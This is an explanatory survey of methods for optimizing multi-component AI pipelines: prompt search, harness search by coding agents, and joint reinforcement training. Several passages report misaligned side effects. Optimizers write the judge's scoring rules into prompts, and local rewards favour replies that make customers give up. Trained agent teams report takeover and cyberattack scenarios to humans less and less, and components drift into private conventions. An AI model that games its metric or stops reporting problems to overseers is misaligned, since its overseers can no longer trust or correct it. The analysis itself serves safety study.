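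Prompt optimizers have less to gain with stronger models. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran the official GEPA code on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts. GEPA gained nothing on HotpotQA, where its original lead over GRPO had been largest. With Qwen it returned the starting prompt, and with DeepSeek the new prompt scored 0.6 points lower, well within noise. On competition mathematics, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen. Much of DeepSeek's improvement came from answer formatting, as the evolved prompt required exact values instead of decimals and only the final answer, in the form the scoring program expected.

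Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gain from GEPA or three other kinds of optimizer on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash. Their main tests used only 20 held-out tasks, too few to reliably detect small gains, but GEPA also brought no significant gain on 190 hard science questions, where it accepted no rewrites in 28 rounds. Yang and Li argue that a better prompt can fix errors of format or misunderstood instructions, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks or lengthen an answer past its limit. On a financial-analysis task with gpt-6, GEPA gained 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they attribute about a quarter of that to GEPA having reconstructed the judge's scoring rules in the prompt.

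Other results fit this account. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimization methods on Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Of 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimized model. All six methods helped on one task, by up to 6.8 points. On that task the model could produce the right output format but didn't do so without being asked. *p1* (2026) gives a related reason why optimization can fail. A search needs prompts whose average scores clearly differ, but when problems vary, a prompt that helps with one may hurt with another, so the averages end up close together. GEPA's success in mathematics is less of an exception than it seems, because a rule about how to write the answer applies to every problem.

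An optimizer's results also depend on its search budget. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that 15 of 21 GEPA runs with 250 calls returned the original prompt unchanged, compared with only 5% of runs with 1,000 calls. Longer searches can also overfit. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA tuned a command-line agent in two phases, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The added lines were lessons named after particular tasks, and they made the agent worse on new tasks.

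A support company with a recent model should therefore expect modest gains unless its pipeline has quirks that no model could know beforehand, such as the invented link between the label "account details" and the address history.

### How blame reaches one component

In the invented round, the router arguably handled the message correctly, since the customer did ask about the delivery of a card. It would be fairer to attribute the error to the retriever, which didn't use the address history, or to the checker, which tested the reply only against the page the retriever had found. The optimizer still changed the router's prompt because that prompt was next in turn to be updated.

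The credit assignment problem is working out how much each component contributed to a result. The simplest method is to change one component at a time and measure the final score. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found this slow and no more effective than the alternatives, partly because a change to one component may show no benefit until another improves. MIPRO estimates each component's contribution statistically, by comparing many trials in which the components' prompts vary at the same time.

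GEPA relies on the trace, which lets the rewriting model connect a bad reply to an earlier decision. But the standard version doesn't need to identify the component most at fault. The rotation picks a component, the rewriting model looks for something that component could have done differently, and a test of the whole pipeline shows whether the change helped. The search can therefore tolerate wrong diagnoses, which is useful because language models are poor at diagnosing failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) starts from how badly models do when asked directly for the earliest step whose error made a run fail.

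More specific feedback makes the diagnosis easier. In the HotpotQA tests, the scoring program listed the documents still missing after each search step, so each component got feedback on its own stage. If a company records only whether a ticket stayed closed, its rewriting model has less information about what went wrong.

TextGrad passes criticism backwards through the pipeline, a method modelled on backpropagation, which trains neural networks by sending an error signal back from the output through each layer. In the algorithm that *TextGrad* (2024) describes, a language model starts from criticism of the final result and works back towards the inputs, at each step turning criticism of an output into criticism of whatever produced it. The criticism that reaches a prompt is its "textual gradient", which *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024)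 also defines as a criticism in natural language. For the customer who moved house, a complaint about the reply would become a complaint about the retrieved page, and then one about the label. The likeness to calculus is loose, because a real gradient measures how much a small change would alter the score, whereas a textual one is an informed guess, and a wrong guess near the output misdirects everything upstream of it. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison on GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad averaged 59.1, about level with MIPROv2 at 58.7 and below GEPA at 65.2.

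Researchers also disagree about whether a pipeline's prompts need tuning together. *ADOPT* (2025) writes several candidate prompts for each step and then searches over combinations, because the best prompt for one step may depend on the others. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption with 18,000 evaluations and never found a significant interaction between the prompts of different agents. If that holds widely, tuning a pipeline's prompts mostly adds up separate improvements, which is less worrying than components learning to work together. But their test measured only interactions between prompts, so it would miss the dependence in the invented round, where the router's new rule works because of how the retriever's unchanged code behaves.

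### Prompts that serve the whole

GEPA's prompts contain dependences of this kind. In the HotpotQA pipeline, one component writes the query for a second search. Its original prompt was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of what the first search found. The evolved prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini adds that the first search usually covers one entity or aspect, that the component's purpose is to find the missing documents, and that it should not simply rephrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the component should search for the region. This would be poor advice for a first search, so the prompt depends on the component's position in the pipeline.

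The router's rule goes further, because it makes the router less accurate as judged by the staff who label tickets. But the pipeline solves more tickets, so an optimizer that measures only solved tickets would keep the rule. Drexler's case for structured services rested partly on limiting the information each component has. Prompt optimization works against such limits because it adds facts about the rest of the pipeline to a component's prompt whenever they raise the score. It can even add the metric, as GEPA partly did when it reconstructed the judge's rules for gpt-6. A component's instructions can then describe the outcome although nobody told the component to pursue it. The instructions are at least in plain text, so a person who reads the prompt can find and delete a strange rule.

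Some optimizers try to limit each prompt to its own component's job. *CEPO* (2026) instructs the rewriting model to judge each agent only by its own inputs and outputs, ignoring hidden reasoning upstream and corrections downstream. *TextResNet* (2026) separates what the component should have done from feedback that belongs to earlier components, and has the rewriting model ignore that feedback. Under either rule, the router would probably have kept its accurate label, and the company would have had to fix the retriever.

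## Searching over the code that connects the components

A prompt optimizer can reword the drafter's instructions, but it can't add a second retrieval step or make the pipeline keep notes between steps. Those changes require editing the harness. Since early 2026, outer loops have increasingly rewritten the harness too, using a coding agent (a language model that reads files, runs programs and edits code) in place of an engineer.

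The language model M stays fixed, and the search looks for the harness H with the highest expected score:

$$H_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{H} J(H), \qquad J(H) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, \tau)\,]$$

Here x is a task, τ is the record of one run of M inside H, r is the score of that run, and J(H) is the average score over all tasks and runs. In practice the search estimates this average on a sample of tasks, called the search set. The formula doesn't limit what H contains. H is a program, so it may include a calculator, a planner or calls to other models.

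ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems, 2025), a forerunner of this approach, has a language model program new agents, drawing on an archive of its earlier designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another forerunner, has a coding agent rewrite its own code. It is named after the Gödel Machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 as a program that may change any part of itself, including the part that makes the changes, once it has verified that the change helps. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes how recent systems put this idea into practice through evolutionary search over many versions.

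### How Meta-Harness searches

Lee and colleagues released Meta-Harness in March 2026. It works like this:

1. The researchers supply a few existing harnesses. The program runs each on the search set and saves its code, scores and traces in a folder.
2. A coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) looks through the folders with ordinary file commands and tries to work out why earlier candidates failed.
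3. The agent writes two or three new harnesses, usually a single Python file each.
4. A quick check discards any that do not run. The others run on the search set.
5. The program saves their code, scores and traces, and the next round begins.
6. After about 20 rounds, the best candidates run on test tasks that the agent has not seen.

GEPA picks each parent from its Pareto frontier by a fixed rule, whereas Meta-Harness lets the agent choose what to build on. Access to full traces of earlier runs matters most. In text classification, an agent given only earlier code and scores wrote harnesses with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries of the runs raised this to 34.9%, and giving the agent full traces raised it to 50.0%.

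The log of one search shows how the agent used them. The search used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The first two candidates each changed the program's logic and reworded the prompt, and both scored worse than the starting harness. The agent noticed that they shared a new instruction telling the model to clean up after itself, which led it to delete things the task still needed. It then tested the logic changes alone, and they scored only 1.1 points below the starting harness. Three more changes to the control flow and prompt also failed. The seventh candidate scored highest, and it kept the original control flow and prompt wording. It added about 80 lines that run one command at the start to list the files, programming languages and tools on the machine, and put the list in the first prompt.

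### What it achieved

| Test | Comparison harness | Comparison score | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets used in the search | ACE, designed by hand | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Text classification, nine new datasets | ACE | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | No retrieval of solved problems | 34.1% | 38.8% |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA, a starting point of the search | 74.7% | 76.4% |
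| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Goose, the best earlier agent | 35.5% | 37.6% |

The gains are uneven. On the three classification datasets, most of the improvement came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%, while accuracy on a chemistry dataset fell from 16% to 14%. In mathematics, keyword search over the same solved problems already reached 37.5%. Lee and colleagues used one of the five mathematics models, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness, though they describe all five as held out. The harness still helped the other four models, by 1.6 to 8.7 points.

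The TerminalBench-2 result is weaker evidence because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for strings copied from particular tasks, but a harness can be overfitted to a set of tasks without containing such strings. Another agent, ForgeCode, scored higher with Opus (81.8%), though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score.

Meta-Harness had mixed results in later tests on separate tasks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, searched on some groups of tasks and tested on others. Meta-Harness scored 53.2% against the starting harness's 53.0% on a simulated smartphone, 35.3% against 37.3% on software repair, and 43.3% against 40.0% on command-line tasks. Their own optimizer gained 9 to 10 points on each. They had an interest in their optimizer doing better, but they separated the tasks more strictly than the original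 TerminalBench-2 experiment did.

Harness searches also benefit from trying many times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares another harness-search method with plain repetition, giving each five attempts per task. On a corrected version of TerminalBench-2, repetition with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks when a test program could pick out a correct attempt. A single attempt solved 69.7% with the searched harness and 67.6% with the original. Without the test program, the model chose among its own five attempts and still did better (72.3% against 67.4%).

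The cost of repeated attempts grows with every task, however, while a company pays for a harness search once. A support desk can't send a customer five replies and keep the one that works, but it could draft five and choose one to send. Wang and colleagues also found that search did better in long games with unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback, where rewriting the harness for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed one by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a second set of games.

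### Searching a tree of harnesses

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessFlow*, took the choice of parent away from the coding agent. Their method borrows from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to divide their effort between promising moves and neglected ones. Each node of the tree is a complete harness, and each branch is a rewrite. To choose the next parent, the program takes the five highest-scoring harnesses and draws one with probability

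$$\pi(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{exploit}}(i) + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{explore}}(i)$$

The first term favours high scores. The second is proportional to 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of rewrites that already start from that harness, so a harness with no rewrites gets four times the weight of one with three. Hong and colleagues set ε to 0.35. With ε at 0 or 1, the average test score on three benchmarks fell from 79.3% to about 74%.

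The comparison of HarnessFlow with Meta-Harness gave both methods the same coding agent and 15 attempts, and used separate test tasks. Across six benchmarks, the starting harnesses averaged 58.6%, Meta-Harness 65.5% and HarnessFlow 69.5%. The best hand-built product, OpenAI's Codex, averaged 64.8% with the same underlying model and cost more than twice as much per task to run as HarnessFlow. Part of HarnessFlow's lead comes from its agent's library of reusable components, since removing the library lowered the score by 1.6 points on three benchmarks.

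### Fitting the harness to a cheaper model

A harness search can also make up for a weaker model. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested three small open models on seven routine business tasks, such as auditing attendance records. The best, Gemma 4 26B, averaged 31.4% with a generic harness and 80.2% with one found by search. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89.7% with the generic harness but cost about 24 times as much per task.

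In the budget-approval task, the search replaced an open-ended instruction with a fixed step-by-step plan, cut the list of tools, and added a check that stops the model from sending the same message twice. These changes moved decisions that the small model, Gemma, had made badly into the harness. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's.

Searching over this code works best when the tasks resemble each other. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of different workflows within a task, the accuracy of the optimized systems fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. The harnesses also had to fit each model's faults, so they did not transfer well between small models. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, reached only 25.0% on average.

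### Optimizing the optimizer

The search procedure is itself a harness. It has prompts, tools, a scoring rule and a number of rounds, so another loop can tune it. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, describe such a two-level design. In the inner loop, a worker attempts one task, an evaluator scores the attempt and diagnoses its faults, and a third agent rewrites the worker's harness. The outer loop treats this whole arrangement as a blueprint Λ and looks for

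$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ S(t, \Lambda, K) \right]$$

where S is the best score that K rounds of the inner loop reach on task t. A change to the evaluator's prompt, for example, survives only if workers end up with better scores across many tasks.

This outer loop explicitly rewards a pipeline for being a good optimizer, whereas most reward a pipeline for doing its job, whether or not anything inside it searches. Seong and colleagues plan to ship the blueprint as a product. Customers would then be buying a system that outer optimization had selected for its ability to raise scores on unfamiliar tasks. They report no experiments, so how well it works is unknown.

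Zhou tested a related design on text-based games. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the game, rewrites the harness, and rewrites the code that governs the rewriting. The program that runs this top level never changes, and the model doesn't control the scores or the data splits. The table gives the percentage of each game completed.

| Game | Original harness | Harness search | Harness search that also revises itself |
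|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |

Those results come from new episodes of the same games. The version with the extra level did slightly better on two of the three sets of held-out puzzles and slightly worse on the third. In NetHack, a much harder game, neither version made progress, because the model played too badly to produce useful feedback.

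### What the searches add

| Kind of structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Planning | A route-finder works out how to reach a target in a puzzle (Zhou) |
| Memory | The harness stores past labelled examples and looks them up for each new case (Lee and colleagues) |
| Persistence | An agent that deals with a simulated user continues troubleshooting (Hong and colleagues) |
| Self-checking | The model drafts a label, then sees examples for and against it (Lee and colleagues) |
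| Information | The first prompt lists what is installed on the machine (Lee and colleagues) |
| Restriction | A check blocks repeated messages, and a filter hides unneeded tools (Yang and colleagues) |

People usually have planning, memory, persistence and self-checking in mind when they call a system an agent. If outcome search tends to add these features, tuning a pipeline for results would make it more goal-directed even when nobody wants that.

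Some evidence supports this. In Zhou's hardest set of puzzles, the best development score rose from 0.22 to 0.56 over five rounds as the search added plan tracking, a map, route-finding and movement between rooms. The route-finder is an optimizer in the plain sense that it searches for a path to a target, although the target is a square on a map and the search ends when the game does. In Hong and colleagues' work with a simulated user, reviews of planned actions, organized evidence and continued troubleshooting raised the validation score from 59.4% to 81.3%. Park and colleagues found that the changes most likely to pass testing were new tools (83% accepted) and changes to the agent's loop (71%).

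But coding agents rarely propose such changes on their own. When Park and colleagues let theirs edit freely, 91.5% of its changes were to prompts, tool descriptions and reminders. More agent-like designs also don't always perform best. Meta-Harness's self-checking classifier was the cheapest of its eight best designs but also the least accurate, at 40.1%, against 48.6% for a design that made a single, better-informed call. *Vestrum* (2026), a method that uses long runs to learn where a harness should check its own work, tried components that audit the final answer but did not keep them. Yang and colleagues found no successful harness that created sub-agents, and several of their best results came from taking choices away from the model.

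It is also hard to tell what a search added from what was already in the starting harness. Human engineers wrote the completion checklist in the winning TerminalBench-2 harness, for example. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a cleaner starting point, a harness with one shell command, a short prompt and no skills or sub-agents.

Task length probably explains much of the difference. In long games, a harness does better if it remembers and plans, while in routine paperwork it does better if it keeps a weak model on a fixed path. Most published searches use benchmarks of long, many-step tasks, so they probably overstate how often a search would add a planner to an ordinary business pipeline. The support desk is between the two. Most tickets need one good reply, but a search scored on closed tickets could well add code that keeps trying on the difficult ones.

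### Drawing out abilities or adding new ones

A better score may mean that the model now succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, or that it solves tasks it never solved before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, published in October, call the first elicitation and the second expansion. They ran Meta-Harness with a newer coding agent, Claude Opus 5, and tested the original and optimized harnesses up to 128 times on every task. Their measure, pass@k, is the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts:

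$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

N is the number of tasks, n the number of attempts at each, and c_i the number of successes on task i. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. A task that the model solves twice in 64 attempts adds little to pass@1 but counts as solved at pass@64. Elicitation therefore raises the left end of the curve, while expansion raises both ends.

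For text classification, most of the gain came from elicitation. The table compares GPT-OSS-20B on the criminal-charges dataset with the larger GPT-OSS-120B using the original harness.

| System | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, original harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| Small model, optimized harness | 44.0% | 56% |
| Large model, original harness | 28.0% | 60% |

The optimized small model beat the large one on a single attempt, but its lead was gone by the eleventh attempt. It still solved 49 of the 53 tasks that the small model had solved before optimization, no longer solved the other four, and solved seven new ones. Those 49 tasks account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1.

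Pass@64 also rewards variety, which complicates the comparison. The original harness picked new examples for every attempt, so it may have solved a few extra tasks just by answering differently each time. A support company cares mostly about pass@1, because customers get one reply. Even if a search only elicits what the model can already do, that doesn't make it safe. If the model occasionally shows an unwanted behaviour and the metric rewards it, the search could make that behaviour reliable.

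Harness changes did more when the model had to gather information. One HotpotQA question required the model to name the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The optimized harness instead searched for the name returned by the first search, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The model could already read the article but needed the harness to retrieve it. Changing a harness that controls what a model can see and do can expand what the whole system achieves without changing the model.

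Even so, these gains faded on hard questions. Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of the hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts with its original harness, and between 70.7% and 73.2% with the optimized ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.1%. All 40 candidates from one search stayed below the larger model at every number of attempts. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions in the mix. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but the share solved within 128 attempts didn't change.

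On the AppWorld benchmark, the optimized harnesses raised coverage of hard tasks from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The best of them only matched the same model using its original harness with more reasoning effort. The experiments used fairly small open models, and harness search may help stronger models either more or less.

Kim and colleagues also tested the optimized classifier, without further tuning, on three new datasets. At pass@64 it scored 6 to 11 points below the original harness on all three. One reason was a rule in the optimized harness's code that chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. One of the prompts allowed several labels per case, which suits criminal charges, but the rule picked it for a set of banking queries that needed exactly one label each. When a customer wrote that she needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model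 returned both "order physical card" and "country support", and only the second was correct. A support company that used this harness to route customer messages would have the same problem.

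## Training the components together by gradients and reinforcement

Prompt search and harness search don't change the models' weights, so a person can read everything the search changed. Joint training adjusts the weights according to the final result. Each ticket that stays closed or reopens then directly changes the weights of the support desk's router, instead of only influencing which training setup the company keeps. What the router learns is spread over millions or billions of numbers.

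### Passing the error back

If each component is a function whose output changes smoothly with its input, the chain rule of calculus can carry the final error back through all of them. Suppose the support company wants to forecast how many minutes of staff time a ticket will need. One component turns a feature of the ticket, x, into a severity score h = ax. The next turns severity into minutes, y = bh. With t as the true number of minutes and L = (y − t)² as the loss, the gradients for the two weights are

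$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2(y-t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2(y-t)\,b\,x$$

If x = 2, a = 1, b = 3 and t = 9, the severity is 2 and the forecast is 6 minutes, so 2(y − t) is −6. The gradient for b is −12 and the gradient for a is −36. Subtracting a hundredth of its gradient from each weight gives a = 1.36 and b = 3.12, which raises the forecast to about 8.5 minutes.

The first component learned without anyone supplying a correct severity score, because its gradient came through b, the weight the second component applies to its output. The final error therefore doesn't determine what "severity" means. Any pair of weights with ab = 4.5 forecasts this ticket perfectly, whether the severity comes out as 2 or as 9. If managers had been reading the severity scores, joint training could change the scale of those scores while the forecasts kept improving.

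### When components exchange text

Language-model components pass each other words, and a word can't change by a small amount, so the chain rule can't carry gradients back through a sampled word or tool call. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by making whole outputs more or less likely, depending on how the rollout ended.

Say the router draws a label z with probability π₁(z | x), the drafter draws a reply y with probability π₂(y | x, z), and the reward R is 1 if the ticket stays closed and 0 if it reopens. For the weights θₖ of either component,

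$$\nabla_{\theta_k} \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - B)\,\nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_k\right]$$

This is the policy-gradient estimate, also called the score-function estimate. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of each rollout's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Because the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, the gradient is also an average over rollouts, which can be estimated by sampling. A rollout's probability includes the product of π₁ and π₂, so its logarithm includes log π₁ + log π₂, and each component's gradient keeps only its own term. Whatever happens between the components, such as a database lookup or a change in a customer's mood, needs no derivative. Subtracting the baseline B, usually the average reward, reduces noise, and R − B is called the advantage.

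The estimate is right on average but often wrong on a single ticket. Suppose that for customers who have moved house, the router picks "account details" 20% of the time and "card delivery" 80%, and that tickets stay closed 70% of the time after "account details" and 30% after "card delivery". In 24% of rollouts the router picks the worse label and the ticket stays closed anyway, and in 6% it picks the better label and the ticket is reopened. So 30% of the updates push the router the wrong way. Training works only because the other 70% outweigh them over many rollouts.

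### Which component gets the credit

The simplest scheme gives every component the same advantage, so the drafter shares the credit for a good label and the blame for a bad one. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed schemes that assign credit at levels from a single token (a word or part of one) to the whole team. Only one of the 84 works in the survey's pool explicitly estimated how the outcome would have changed if a particular message had been different.

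The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers several ways to isolate one agent's contribution. M-GRPO compares outcomes across different line-ups of the team. SHARP samples many partial teams to work out each agent's share of the result. A third method has a language model read the whole conversation and judge each agent's contribution. M-GRPO also lets designers train the agents separately. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), the main agent and its sub-agents run on different models and servers, and the sub-agents' server reads the main agent's rewards from a shared database before updating its own model.

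### Optimas: a reward for each component

*Optimas* replaces the shared signal with a local reward function for each component. This is a model that reads the component's input and output and returns a score. All the local rewards share one small language model, with a separate final layer for each component. The designers want each local reward to agree with the global reward, R, which scores the final result. For any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻ that component k might produce from input xₖ, the alignment property requires

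$$r_k(x_k, y^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^-]$$

The averages on the right run over the behaviour of the later components in their current form.

To build the router's local reward, the program would run the desk up to the router, sample two labels for one ticket, and run the rest of the pipeline several times from each. The reward model learns to give a higher score to the label with the better average result. Designers can then train the router mostly on its own, without a full run for every trial.

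In each round, the program picks a component at random and tries to improve it with a suitable method: reinforcement learning for weights, prompt search for prompts, or sampling for numerical settings. It keeps the change only if the whole pipeline then scores better on a small validation set. An accepted change can make the other components' local rewards less accurate. For example, once the drafter can look up address histories, the router's label matters less. The program therefore collects a few fresh pairs and updates the reward models before the next round.

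| Pipeline | Before tuning | Best competing method | *Optimas* | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (Amazon) | 21.2 | 21.9 (plain policy gradient) | 24.2 | 99 |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 57.5 | 67.9 (model selection) | 69.1 | 500 |
| Biomedical retrieval (STaRK-Prime) | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 | 96 |
| Multi-article questions (HotpotQA) | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 | 100 |
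| Code generation (BigCodeBench) | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 | 70 |

*Optimas* reports an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but two of the five ratios in that average use a weaker baseline. The Amazon ratio leaves out the policy-gradient result, and the BigCodeBench ratio uses TextGrad, which did worse than no tuning at all. The average is about 10.6% if every ratio uses the highest competing score. Most of the test sets are also small, and the gain over the untuned Amazon pipeline is three shopping histories out of 99. That pipeline was the only one of the five with trainable weights. In the others, *Optimas* tuned prompts, model choices and numerical settings. The evidence for using local rewards to train weights is therefore weaker than the reported average suggests, although the plain policy gradient did worse on the same task with more than three times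 the data.

If the alignment property holds, raising one component's local reward while the others stay fixed can't lower the expected final score. Under some further assumptions, repeating this step leads to a configuration that no change to any single component can improve. A better configuration may still exist, because the procedure can miss two changes that help only when made together.

In practice, the property holds only to the extent that the reward models predict accurately. They ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on PubMedQA to 91% on BigCodeBench. A general-purpose model prompted to judge the same outputs did no better than chance.

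"Aligned" here means aligned with the metric. On HotpotQA, one local reward learned to score short answers higher because the metric penalizes extra words, and the tuned prompt limited the answer's length. That was harmless, but at the support desk, an accurate local reward would also give high scores to replies that make customers give up. The drafter still gets a score for its own output alone, and that score is a forecast of the outcome.

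### Training an orchestrator with its team

Many newer systems replace the fixed pipeline with an orchestrator, a language model that splits up the task, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines their reports. Designers then have to decide how much of the system to train on the outcome.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, chose to train only the orchestrator. As *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains, a correct final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did its job, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed, so the team kept the sub-agents frozen at fixed checkpoints. The reward had three terms:

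$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards starting sub-agents, because an orchestrator otherwise tends to settle into doing everything itself. The orchestrator can exploit that term by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot reduced both weights to zero during training, which left only the reward for the outcome. It also limited each run's critical steps, which count only the longest branch in each parallel group, so three sub-agents that take 4, 6 and 20 steps side by side count as 20 steps.

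On wide searches, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. The product now allows up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps per task, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained the main agent and its sub-agents together and filtered the credit each sub-agent received. During training, a judge given the right answer labels each sub-agent's report helpful, harmful or neutral. A helpful report can't receive a negative advantage, a harmful one can't receive a positive one, and a neutral one receives the same credit as the team. If the team succeeds despite a misleading report, the main agent gets credit but the sub-agent that wrote the report doesn't. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this filter added 2.49 points over joint training with shared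 credit and shortened the critical path by 24.5%.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) drops individual credit altogether. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same 120-billion-parameter model, and every token that any of them writes receives the same advantage. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The full team beat a single agent on 12 of the 16, by 3.6 points on average. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain, so the benefit of using a team was mostly speed.

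Sharing the reward matters most when one component's work is useful only through another's. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four identical agents one private number and asked the team for the full sorted list. Teams trained on a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Individual rewards did worse because agents learned to wait for the others' numbers, and many never sent their own. In a maze that any agent could solve alone, individual rewards did about as well as shared ones. The models were small and each condition had a single training run, but most pipelines resemble the sorting task, since a component such as a router cannot close a ticket by itself.

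Shared rewards also produced habits that nobody had specified. In the Avalon teams, "lead" roles grew from about 1% to 11% of hires on software projects, and the share of runs that included a peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Zarov and colleagues also tested the teams in three scenarios where an agent could tell a human that something was going wrong. At every stage of training, the agents nearly always refused to do harm themselves. But reporting to humans declined persistently in two scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, and dipped and recovered in the third. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, the teams lost an unrewarded habit rather than pursued secrecy. A support desk trained the same way might close more tickets while passing fewer of its problems on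 to managers.

### One model in place of a cascade

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, went further and merged its components. Recommendation systems usually work as a cascade, in which a lightweight first stage retrieves candidates from a huge catalogue, a rough ranking narrows them down, and a finer ranking orders the rest. Each stage has its own objective, and later stages can't recover a good video that an earlier one dropped. The survey *GR-LLMs* (2025) cites these misaligned objectives and propagating errors as reasons to replace the cascade with one model.

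*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model that generates recommendations directly, and watch time rose by 1.6% in Kuaishou's main feed. The later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions with the existing cascade in live A/B tests on apps with 400 million daily users.

| App | Change in time spent, one model | Change with a reward model selecting among its outputs |
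|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |

The single model only matched the cascade on time spent, and adding back a second stage produced the lead. The gains were much larger in local services, such as vouchers for nearby shops, where sales value rose by 21%. *OneLoc* (2025) gives almost identical figures for a one-week test on 10% of traffic, so the two probably describe the same experiment. Cost may have mattered as much as quality, since *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts the model's running cost at 10.6% of the cascade's.

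These results fit the claim that end-to-end systems perform better where data is plentiful. But a single model has no intermediate lists, so an engineer who wonders why a video never appeared can't check which stage dropped it, as they could in a cascade.

### Private codes at the interfaces

A pipeline can keep its components separate and still lose readable interfaces, as the severity score showed. Researchers found the same problem in human language well before today's language models. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), two pretrained models translated through a third language, and tuning them jointly on the final translation pulled that middle language away from normal human use. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which agents first learn human language from text and then drift from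 it when they are tuned on task success. Developers now train large language models in much the same order.

Drift can happen without visibly damaging the text. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) had a speaker identify a target for a listener, and compared how often the jointly trained listener and a human listener got it right. The gap in accuracy grew as the joint reward updated more of the components. It appeared even when the messages were fluent and accurately described the target, because the speaker and listener had developed their own conventions.

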